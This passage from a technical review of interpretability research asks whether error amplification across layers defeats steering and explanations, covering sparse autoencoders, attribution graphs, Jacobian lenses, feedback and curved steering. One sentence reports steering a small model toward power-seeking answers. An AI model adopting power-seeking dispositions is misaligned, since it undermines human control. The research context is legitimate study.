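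| Task | Linear accessibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Sequences | +0.81 | −0.83 |
| Arithmetic | +0.72 | −0.99 |
| Analogies | +0.87 | −0.92 |
| Geography | +0.76 | −0.73 |
| All five together | +0.78 | −0.71 |

Steering failed where sensitivity was high, and in three of the five tasks sensitivity tracked success more closely than accessibility did. This appears to be good evidence for the chaos explanation.

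But depth could explain much of the match. In this model, steering works mainly in late layers, where accessibility is high and sensitivity is mostly low, so any quantity that falls steadily with depth would correlate with steering success. After correction for layer number, accessibility still had an overall correlation of +0.51 with steering success. The paper reports no such correction for sensitivity, so we can't tell whether sensitivity helps predict steering success once the layer number is known.

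Growth accumulated across layers also explains the arithmetic values poorly. Sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. A random push of fixed length had 2.5 times as much effect at layer 18 as at layer 24, which implies an exponential growth rate of about 0.15 per layer. If the state also gets longer over those layers, as residual-stream vectors tend to, the growth relative to the state is smaller. At layer 25, the last one, sensitivity jumped to 1,469. Growth across many layers can't explain this high value, because hardly any of the network remains after layer 25.

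The paper also tested whether accessibility predicts which *concepts* can be steered. Across 24 pairs such as Europe/Asia and solid/liquid, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with correlations of +0.86 to +0.91 in five models. There is no matching test for sensitivity, but a network's general sensitivity seems unlikely to explain these differences, because they occur within the same network. In Gemma, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by about 20 percentage points, while steering between "ancient" and "modern" had no effect.

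Accessibility also has weaknesses as a predictor of steering success. Many of the concepts had almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect, which inflates the correlation between the two. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. The two measures are also partly correlated by construction, because both depend on how the model's readout scores a single next token.

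How steering failed is perhaps more informative than the correlations. The researcher tried to steer Gemma to answer "Paris" to questions about London. This worked at layer 22, where the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". At layer 13, the completions were identical to those without steering. If the later layers had amplified every small change, steering at layer 13 should have altered the completions, even if unpredictably.

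The paper attributes such failures to how the model represents the information. For sequences such as the days of the week, the nonlinear probe could find the answer in more than half of the prompts from layer 1, but the model's readout did not reach 10% until layer 19. A trained linear probe classified the target answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. So a direction can separate two groups of hidden states even if the model doesn't use it to choose its answer.

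The paper labels one group of failures the "chaotic regime". This group contains 10% to 27% of the failed prompts, depending on the task, and has high sensitivity and hidden states far from the average. The most common group, with 30% to 90% of failures, consists of prompts whose hidden states already pointed away from the concept. High sensitivity in a group of failures doesn't show that sensitivity caused them, and the paper suggests only trying a neighbouring layer as a remedy. Still, amplified error is most likely to be responsible for failures in the chaotic group, and this deserves a direct test.

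### Resistance, excess strength and interchangeable vectors

Steering can also fail because the model corrects for it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to push models off topic while they were answering. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question 3.8% of the time, even though the push was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features that the researchers had linked to staying on topic made repeated attempts at an answer 25% less common.

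This recovery takes place over generated tokens, so it is weak evidence about growth across layers. But the text moves back towards its original course, which is damping, the opposite of chaos. At 3.8%, explicit recovery is too rare to explain most steering failures, though a model could also resist steering without any explicit sign in the text.

An informal experiment in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that larger models may be harder to steer towards a false fact. Its author used the difference between the hidden states for "owl" and "hawk" to push Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer fairly easily, while the largest became incoherent before giving it. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. A commenter suggests instead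 that simple vectors push the more complex states of larger models outside their usual range. Chaos could also produce incoherence, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. The author tested the full range of sizes on only one factual question and checked capability with five coding problems.

Excess strength has a better theory. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering with strength α changes each token's score from s to s + αm. Here m is how strongly the vector favours that token. For a model that turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, the rate at which a token's probability p changes is

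dp/dα = p · (m − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its m is above this average. As steering gets stronger, probability moves to the most favoured tokens and the average rises. Once the average passes a token's own m, that token starts to lose. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then decline, until only the most favoured ones are left.

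Steering therefore works within a range of strengths. A weaker vector has too little effect, and a stronger one makes the model concentrate on too few tokens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, strong steering of refusals likewise made the text repeat itself. This failure is drastic but orderly, and using less strength avoids it. The simplified model can't become chaotic, because only a linear readout follows the steered state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments on eleven language models are better evidence, and they supported the predictions.

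A strong push may also take the hidden state somewhere it would not normally go. Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steered states leave the set of states that prompts can produce. Amplification could contribute to steering's failure if the push moves the state across the edge of a stable region. But the horizon formula assumes that any small error grows steadily, which is not what happens at these edges.

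*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* raises a different problem, which is that many vectors may do the same job. The idea of its proof is simple. For small pushes, the change in the output scores is approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian from the steered state to the output. Suppose that some other direction w has no first-order effect, so Jw = 0. Then

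J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w steers the model just as v does. Since w can have any length, there are infinitely many such vectors, and behaviour alone can't show which one the model "really" uses.

The proof requires a direction w that has no effect, and the paper argues that large models generally have such directions. But J differs from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if w has no effect on any of them. This is a much stronger condition than having no effect on one prompt.

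In the paper's main experiment, the researchers steered a Llama model and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and compared the results on 100 prompts. The average difference in trait scores was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers treat as negligible. They also found that steering vectors produced by two different methods often pointed in very different directions, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

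If the network greatly amplified any small addition, the random vectors should have disrupted steering, but they didn't. The test may have been easy to pass, though, because the random addition is relatively tiny if the steering vector is much longer than 1, and a formality score can stay the same while the wording changes completely. The comparison of methods also has a weakness, since two vectors would look equivalent if neither had much effect.

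Even if the result is right, it doesn't explain why steering fails. If many vectors work, it should be easier to find one. The result is a problem for interpretation, though, because a vector that makes a model more polite may not be the model's own representation of politeness.

### Autoencoder error compared with random error

Researchers can calculate a sparse autoencoder's explanation error exactly, so they can test whether the error's size or its direction disrupts the model's output. They take a hidden state x and its reconstruction x̂, at distance ε from x, and choose a random point at the same distance from x. They run the remaining layers from both points and measure how far each shifts the model's next-token probabilities. If the network amplified all errors alike, the two shifts should be about equal.

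*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind and confirmed that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions significantly more than replacing it with a random point. Both errors had the same length and passed through the same layers, so the larger change must come from the direction of the autoencoder's error, not from general chaos.

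The replication also showed that the original comparison had exaggerated the difference. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Uniformly random noise is spread over all directions, so much of it falls in those the model may barely use. For a fairer comparison, the researchers tried noise that matched the variation of real states, and also shifts towards other real states. The effects of both were generally closer to those of the autoencoder's error. At layer 6, the matched noise had almost the same effect as the error, but results at other layers varied considerably.

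An autoencoder's error thus probably does about as much damage as one would expect from any other error in directions that the model uses. The test measures only the final effect, so it can't rule out that the network amplifies these errors from layer to layer. But the same damage could occur without exponential growth if a single later layer uses the missing information.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared the states in another way, by moving a hidden state gradually towards a target and recording when the output changed sharply. This typically happened after about 41 steps when the target was a real hidden state or its reconstruction, and after about 52 when it was a random state. Reconstructions therefore behaved much like real states. The model responded slightly less to them than to real states, which suggests that the autoencoder had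 lost some information. Both studies date from 2024 and used GPT-2, and no known replication covers a large current model.

Reconstruction error does harm a model's performance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions made it perform like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which is the mild end of Bushnaq's estimate. The survey also says that researchers have not adequately measured how the error affects generated text.

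*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original hidden state. Larger autoencoders also have high error on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. Much of the error therefore follows a pattern that a better tool might learn.

Some problems with autoencoders would exist even if no layers followed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an idealised case in which every hidden state lies along a single line, x = av, where v has length 1 and a can vary. The obvious dictionary has features pointing along that line. But an autoencoder can also use two features that lean away from v by an angle θ on opposite sides. Adding them in equal amounts cancels the sideways parts and reconstructs x perfectly. If a researcher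 then removes one of the two, the sideways part of the other is left over, and the length of the error is

|a| / (2 cos θ)

At θ = 80°, this is almost three times the length of the state. Removing a feature from an apparently perfect autoencoder can therefore cause a large error immediately, with no amplification. Infinitely many such dictionaries also exist, and features in one can be nearly perpendicular to those in another.

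Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, but *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that much of this difference came from stopping training too early. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when features from different runs were no more similar than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 further passes, to an average of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical features. If training had been chaotic, the extra passes should have made the features less similar.

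## Local methods: following one input a few layers at a time

The argument's third premise is that no method can stop errors from growing through the layers. One reply is that an explanation of the computation can restart from the model's true hidden state every few layers, before the explanation's errors become large.

### How much resetting helps

Suppose, as before, that an account makes a new error of size d at every layer and that all the errors line up in the worst direction. If each layer multiplies the existing errors by a, the total after L layers is

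d(1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−1)) = d(a^L − 1)/(a − 1)

If the account returns to the true state every k layers, the sum never has more than k terms, and the error never exceeds

d(a^k − 1)/(a − 1)

The depth of the model, L, no longer matters. The table gives the largest error in an 80-layer model as a multiple of d.

| Growth per layer (a) | No resets | Reset every 8 layers | Reset every 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
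| 1.05 | 970 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.22 | 37 million | 18 | 5.5 |
| 1.65 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 83 | 9.9 |

The middle row has the growth rate used earlier, λ = 0.2. If the account picks up a new 1% error at every layer and is reset every four layers, it is never off by more than 5.5%. Even in the bottom row, where errors grow too fast for 64-bit arithmetic to stay accurate over the full depth, the error stays below 10%. So the third premise is false for any account that can keep consulting the model.

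But resets leave gaps. The account of layers 1 to 4 ends at a slightly wrong state, and the account of layers 5 to 8 starts from the right one. Nothing in the account explains the difference, which can be as large as 5.5d. The real network carries this unexplained part forward along with everything else, and by the output it may have grown by a factor of a⁷⁶. Adding up all the gaps, each with its later growth, gives

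[d(a^k − 1)/(a − 1)] · (1 + a^k + a^(2k) + … + a^(L−k)) = d(a^L − 1)/(a − 1)

which is exactly the total without resets. Resetting makes each step of the account accurate, but it doesn't reduce the share of the output that the unexplained parts could be responsible for. Someone who wants to know what the model represents at layer 40 can ignore this. Someone who wants to know whether the listed steps were enough to produce the answer has to follow the gaps to the output and measure their effect.

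This total is a worst case. In the 12-layer Pythia model that Farid measured, errors grew perhaps fourfold relative to the state across all its layers, so the gaps would matter far less there than the table suggests.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one output from one prompt. Its nodes are features from a trained dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the edge strengths come from Jacobians calculated for that prompt.

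The graph deals with the gaps by giving them nodes of their own. Features never reconstruct a layer's output perfectly, so the graph includes an error term:

error = true output of the layer − sum of the features

The features and the error together equal the true output, so each layer starts from the true state. The error terms also have edges to later nodes, which show how much of the answer the graph leaves unexplained. If error terms supplied 40% of the total contribution to an answer, the features would account for at most 60% of it. A reader can use this share to judge whether the explanation is good enough, without relying on a general estimate of λ.

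Attribution graphs also simplify attention. Attention first calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The first step is strongly nonlinear, so attribution graphs hold the weights fixed at their values from the actual run. The second step is then an ordinary weighted sum.

An account that holds attention weights fixed can fail when the hidden state changes. Suppose that attention scores of 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "London" give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If someone changes the hidden state so that the score for "London" rises to 4, the weights swap, but the account would still draw 88% of its information from "Paris". It correctly describes the original run but gives the wrong prediction for the altered one. It also leaves out why the model attended to "Paris", which may be the most interesting part of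 the computation.

### An exact linear equivalent at one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole model. For a given prompt, this produces one matrix per input token, and together the matrices reproduce the model's final hidden state almost perfectly.

The method relies on the fact that every operation in many open models has the form A(x)·x, in which a linear map A, itself dependent on the input, multiplies the input x. One of the activation functions in these models is Swish:

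Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

where the sigmoid function squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so Swish(2) is 1.76. If we fix the sigmoid at 0.881, we get the linear function 0.881x, which is also 1.76 at x = 2.

Golden fixes three things at the values they had in the actual run:

- the sigmoid or similar factor in each activation function
- the number by which each normalisation step divides the hidden state
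- the attention weights

The remaining computation is linear, and standard differentiation software can extract the matrices. The method works only if the layers add no constant terms, because a linear map turns zero into zero.

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The reconstruction had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, which is close to the rounding limit. This seems to contradict the second premise, that every usable description leaves an error.

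However, it is easy to find a matrix that matches a network's output exactly at a single input. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) maps x exactly to y, even if a chaotic process produced y. An exact linear equivalent is therefore no evidence that a network is well behaved. Matrices derived from the model's own components are more informative than an arbitrary one, but their accuracy doesn't show that anyone can understand them.

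They are also long. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million numbers. An eight-token prompt needs eight matrices, so describing the prediction of one token takes about 75 million numbers.

Golden makes the matrices readable by keeping only the few directions in which each one stretches its input most. This works because the matrices have very low effective rank. Translating these directions into words gave sensible results for the later layers. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the directions at layers 25 to 33 of Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only", the word the model went on to predict, became prominent late. But the lists also included "Saddam" and "Elvis", and the words for the early layers were unintelligible. Keeping only a few directions also brings back an explanation error,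 so the readable version isn't exact.

### How far from the input a local account holds

The exact equivalent holds only at the input for which it was calculated. At x = 3, the linear function 0.881x gives 2.64, while the true value of Swish is 2.86. At x = −2, it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. Golden says the matrices for a whole model become extremely different even a short distance from the original input, but doesn't measure that distance. In some simpler networks, such as those built from ReLU units, the function is made of flat pieces, so one matrix can serve for every input on the same piece.

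Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters little for language models, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and no token corresponds to a point slightly away from "bridge". This is a fair reply if the aim is to explain the model's response to actual text, but it doesn't apply to steering, which moves a hidden state to a point that the prompt did not produce.

The ordinary Jacobian better predicts the effect of a small change. At x = 2, the derivative of Swish is 1.09, while the fixed sigmoid is 0.881. If x rises to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109, as the derivative predicts, whereas the function with the fixed sigmoid rises by only 0.088. But multiplying the derivative by x gives 2.18, far from the true value of 1.76. Golden found the same for whole models, where the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. So the matrices with fixed factors show how parts of the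 input add up to the output, but they don't show how the output responds to small changes, which is what the argument from chaos concerns.

A Jacobian J between two layers is too large to read directly, so researchers look for its leading singular directions, the ones it stretches most. To find them without writing out the matrix, they start with a random direction v, multiply it by J and then by its transpose Jᵀ, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along the leading direction by s₁² and the part along the next one by s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the two stretching factors. If these are 10 and 5, the leading part grows 4 times as much as the next one in each round, and about a million times as much over ten rounds.

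A push along a leading direction changes the later state the most for its size, so these directions are natural candidates for steering. But the stretched part of the later state may not affect the output at all, as in the example by Panahi and colleagues, so a researcher still has to test what each direction does.

The Jacobian also has a limited range, and the range depends on how many layers it covers. Suppose that each layer responds linearly as long as the perturbation entering it is smaller than r. If perturbations grow by a factor of a per layer, one that has to stay below r for k layers must start below about

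r / a^(k−1)

With a = 1.22, a Jacobian over four layers is reliable for perturbations up to about 0.55r. Over 80 layers, the limit falls to less than a millionth of r. Covering only a few layers at a time therefore keeps errors small and also keeps the account valid for larger changes.

Few studies have measured how far a local account can be trusted, and nobody seems to have mapped this range for the models in use today. Nettasinghe and Joseph's local linear model stayed accurate over a broad range of the small pushes they tried, but they don't report where the agreement ends. The linear estimate failed on Hu and colleagues' reworded questions, which suggests that ordinary changes of wording can fall outside the range.

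### From many local accounts to one general one

Even a perfect explanation of one prompt does little to explain the next one. Golden hopes that researchers can analyse many prompts and look for patterns, and calls this a difficult but tractable problem. Calculating the full matrices for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. At that speed, a million prompts of that length would take one processor about 116 days and produce roughly 300 terabytes of numbers in 32-bit format. A large company could afford this, but it is much less clear how anyone would turn the results into a general description of the model.

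One solution is to average. Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, use Jacobians in this way to study several of its Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the Jacobian from that layer's hidden state to the final one, and average it over token positions and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

The final states in this average include those of later tokens as well as the current one, so the matrix also reflects what the model may output later. The method, called the Jacobian lens, reads a hidden state by multiplying it by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual readout. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later.

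The lens often reveals intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Each reading starts from the true hidden state, so an error in reading one layer doesn't carry over to the next.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article by an outside writer, describes a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps are unreliable, though. The article reports that, in a test across many questions, a swap produced the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

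These results are some of the better evidence against strong chaos in the later part of a large model. If the effect of a small change depended unpredictably on the prompt, the Jacobians for different prompts would mostly cancel when averaged, and the lens would show noise. Yet even with an average over only 10 text samples, the lens found intermediate steps better than two older methods did, so the Jacobians for different prompts must have a good deal in common.

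In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They rescaled the two parts to the same length and used each to replace the represented item with a new one. The lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A network that amplified all differences equally would not show such a gap. However, the researchers measured success by the model's answers, and the remainder could affect other things.

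The lens's readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, which fits the chaos argument. Early layers have the most layers after them, so the growth of small changes would make a linear approximation least accurate there. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack this kind of content or whether the average Jacobian fails to capture it across so many layers. They also report that some individual Jacobians are so large that the method of averaging can matter. Sensitivity evidently varies greatly across inputs, as it did in the toy networks of Storm and colleagues.

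A more basic problem with averaging is that opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a direction for "good" makes a model more likely to recommend a film in one prompt and less likely in another, where "good" follows "not". If the two effects are equally strong, they average to zero, and the lens misses a direction that affected both outputs. This loss is partly deliberate, since Gurnee and colleagues want to separate what a concept generally disposes the model to say from its use in one context. They describe averaging as giving up exactness on any one prompt in return for a fixed map.

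They also tried holding the attention weights fixed while calculating the Jacobians, as attribution graphs do. The overall results barely changed, and in some tests the resulting directions had a larger effect on the model's answers. Holding attention fixed may therefore lose little when the aim is to find which concepts are active, though it can't explain why the model attends to the tokens it does.

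### Steering by feedback

Steering can use resets too. A program can measure the hidden state at each layer and correct it before the next, much as a driver watches the road and corrects small errors as they occur instead of calculating every turn of the wheel in advance.

Let r be the distance between a feature's actual and intended values. Suppose that each layer multiplies r by a and adds a new disturbance w, and that the controller subtracts K times the error it measures. Then

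r(next) = (a − K) · r + w

Without control (K = 0) and with a = 1.22, the error after 80 layers is about 37 million times w, as in the table above. With K = 0.72, the factor a − K is 0.5, and the error settles at 2w however many layers follow. Choosing K doesn't require a precise value of a, because any K between 0.22 and 2.22 keeps the error bounded. A larger K overcorrects and makes the error grow again.

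Correcting in proportion to the error is called proportional control. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that several popular steering methods are mathematically a form of proportional control. Unlike the driver, they use the *expected* error, calculated in advance from average hidden states, so they don't respond to the state in the current run. The paper proves that proportional control can keep the error bounded for a suitable range of K but can't remove it, just as the example above settles at 2w instead of zero.

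The paper's remedy is a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that adds two terms to the correction. One depends on the sum of all past errors, so if a small error persists, the correction grows until the error disappears. The other depends on how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. The sum works best against a steady disturbance, but the disturbance w may change from one layer to the next because a transformer's layers have different weights.

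*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that first linearises every layer around a representative run of the model. During steering, the method measures how strongly the actual hidden state expresses a feature at each layer and scales the correction to the difference between this measurement and a target.

The size of the correction comes from a trade-off between accuracy and force. For a single layer, the method would choose the correction u that minimises

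q · (a·e − u)² + ρ · u²

where e is the current error, and the weights q and ρ penalise the remaining error and the size of the correction. The best choice is u = a·e·q/(q + ρ). If the two weights are equal and a = 1.22, the error after the layer is 0.61e, so it shrinks even though the layer on its own would have made it grow. The full method plans for all the layers together, working backwards from the last one. The linear model only has to be good enough to choose a sensible correction, because the next measurement reveals whatever it got wrong. If the representative run changes, the layers' linear approximations change with it, and the method has to repeat the calculation.

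Feedback therefore undermines the claim that amplification makes steering impossible in principle. It requires access to the hidden state at every layer, which anyone running an open model has. It also controls only the features it measures. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, holding one feature at its target leaves 4,095 other directions free, and an error in any of them can still grow. Feedback also can't make up for choosing the wrong feature. Using it on the feature labelled "references to coffee" that also responded to "coffin" would have controlled that feature more precisely, but the label would still have been wrong.

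## Nonlinear methods and the risk of explaining too much

Feedback corrects errors after they appear. Another reply to the third premise is that many errors come from describing something curved with straight lines, so a method that follows the curve would make fewer.

### Leaving the circle

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

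Suppose that the loop is a circle of radius 1, with the days 51.4 degrees apart. A step along the circle turns the state by some angle, so it stays at distance 1 from the centre. A straight step of length s that starts out in the direction of the circle ends at distance

√(1 + s²) ≈ 1 + s²/2

from the centre (the approximation holds for small s). A step of 0.1 misses the circle by only 0.005, but ten such steps in the same direction miss it by 0.41. A shortcut through the middle is worse. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the state is just 0.22 from the centre, in a region that no question about weekdays would normally produce. Training never prepared the network for such states, so it may respond to them erratically. A researcher who used straight steps could then conclude that the network is more sensitive than it is.

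This explanation works only for fairly large changes. Halving a straight step along the circle reduces its final distance from the circle to about a quarter, so the curvature hardly matters for very small steps and can't by itself explain a positive Lyapunov exponent. But a perturbation in a random direction leaves the circle immediately, because almost none of it points along the circle. The worst-case exponent may therefore overstate how fast errors grow if an interpretation's errors stay among typical states.

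### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and steered the model by moving its hidden state along that curve. For comparison, they also moved the hidden state in a straight line between the same endpoints. They fitted another curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities to measure how far steering took the outputs from natural ones.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". The table shows how far the outputs deviated from the natural curve in each of the four tasks.

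| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was about 2.8 times better on average. But the two paths end in essentially the same place, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains little from the curve. The interventions also took place at layer 28 of 32, and with so few layers left, the experiment provides little evidence about how errors grow with depth.

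*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern when the aim was to make a model's output match a chosen probability distribution. Steering in a straight line took the output far from the target, while following a curve through typical hidden states kept it much closer.

For most behaviours, nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a general method, polynomial kernel PCA, which adds products of the original coordinates as new coordinates. A circle, for example, satisfies x² + y² = 1, which is a straight line in the coordinates x² and y². The method takes a straight step in the new coordinates and converts the result back approximately. It then restores whatever part of the original state the new coordinates did not capture.

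They compared this curved method with linear steering in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. In multiple-choice tests of four behaviours, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. For example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. In open-ended writing, it had the larger effect in only three of eight comparisons, with one tie. It raised Llama's rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, while linear steering raised it by 86. The paper's claim that the method "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong.

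Some of the wins may also reflect a weak baseline. Linear steering moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by at most 2.9 percentage points, although it raised the same model's scores for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness by 61 to 90 points. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better overall than any of three linear steering methods. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 3.1 out of 4, and the best of the three methods scored 2.56.

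A generative model avoids the need to choose a family of curves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a language model's hidden states. By learning to remove noise from examples, a diffusion model learns what typical examples look like. Image researchers already use such models to turn an unrealistic picture into a realistic one with the same content. Similarly, one could steer a hidden state in a straight line, then use the diffusion model to return it to its usual range.

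The correction can undo part of the steering, though. In the weekday example, a straight step of length 0.90, the distance from one day to the next along the circle, ends 0.34 outside the circle. Moving the state back to the nearest point on the circle leaves it 41.9 degrees from its starting day instead of the intended 51.4. The corrected state may also be typical but wrong for the prompt. A diffusion model may make steering more reliable, but it is another large neural network that nobody can read, so it doesn't explain the first one.

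### Coordinates in which the rule becomes linear

Curved steering changes how a researcher moves a state at one layer. The Koopman approach, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, tries to simplify the rule that carries states from each step to the next. It looks for new coordinates in which a nonlinear rule becomes linear. Take the rule

x(next) = 1.1x
y(next) = 0.5y + x²

The x² makes it nonlinear. If we add a third coordinate z = x², then z(next) = 1.21z, and the rule becomes

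x(next) = 1.1x
y(next) = 0.5y + z
z(next) = 1.21z

which is exactly linear. A single matrix now describes each step, and multiplying copies of the matrix gives the state after any number of steps. Farid cites work by Lusch and colleagues (2017) in which neural networks learned such coordinates from data.

A linear rule would be very useful to an interpreter, but an error in x still grows by 10% per step, so the new coordinates have not made the system less sensitive. A linear rule with finitely many coordinates also can't be chaotic while its states stay within bounds. An exact linear description of a chaotic system would therefore generally need infinitely many coordinates, and any finite list would leave an error. In a transformer, each layer would also need its own matrix.

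Better coordinates can still separate the quantities that grow from those that don't. Suppose that

x(next) = x + 0.2y
y(next) = 0.2x + y

A small error in x or y usually grows in both eventually, so neither seems predictable for long. But the sum x + y grows by 20% per step, while the difference x − y shrinks by 20%. After 20 steps, an error in the sum is 38 times larger and an error in the difference is about 87 times smaller. If the output depends only on the difference, an interpreter can predict it at any depth. Good coordinates can also describe the state more accurately at the start, which extends the prediction horizon by the logarithm of the improvement.

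### Why new coordinates leave the growth rate alone

Real amplification survives any reasonable change of coordinates. Suppose that the new coordinates are smooth and invertible, and that they never stretch or shrink a small distance by more than a factor of C. Over ℓ layers, an error grows from δ to Gδ in the old coordinates. In the new ones, the initial error is between δ/C and Cδ, and the final error is between Gδ/C and CGδ. The growth in the new coordinates is therefore between G/C² and C²G. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of layers gives

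|λ(new) − λ(old)| ≤ 2 ln(C) / ℓ

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as ℓ increases, so the long-run exponent is the same in both coordinate systems.

But the bound can be loose at a transformer's finite depth. If C = 10, new coordinates can change the exponent by at most 0.06 per layer over 80 layers and 0.38 per layer over 12. At λ = 0.2, an error grows about elevenfold over 12 layers, and coordinates with C = 3.3 could cancel all of that growth. Over 80 layers, the error grows about nine-million-fold, and canceling that growth would require a C of about 3,000.

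The right choice of coordinates can even eliminate the growth of errors. If a network never gives two inputs the same hidden state, we can label every hidden state with the input that produced it and use the label as its coordinates. Each layer then leaves the coordinates unchanged, so errors in them don't grow. But this explains nothing, because we still have to run the network to find its output for a given label. All the amplification is still in the conversion between labels and hidden states.

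### Matching any algorithm to any network

The same trick can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't use. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a guard against plausible explanations that have no connection to the network's internals. The paper compares neural networks to the weather and notes that researchers have already applied causal abstraction to weather patterns.

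The test works by swapping. Consider the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does this, a researcher

- finds the part of the hidden state that seems to record the giver's position
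- replaces it with the same part from a sentence in which the first person is the giver
- checks whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would after the same swap

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The relevant part of a hidden state is rarely a single number, so the researcher first trains an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates meant to put the variable in a known place. Most studies allow only linear maps.

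Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is nearly worthless. If a network solves a task, then *any* algorithm for that task passes, provided that four other conditions hold:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output
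- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers

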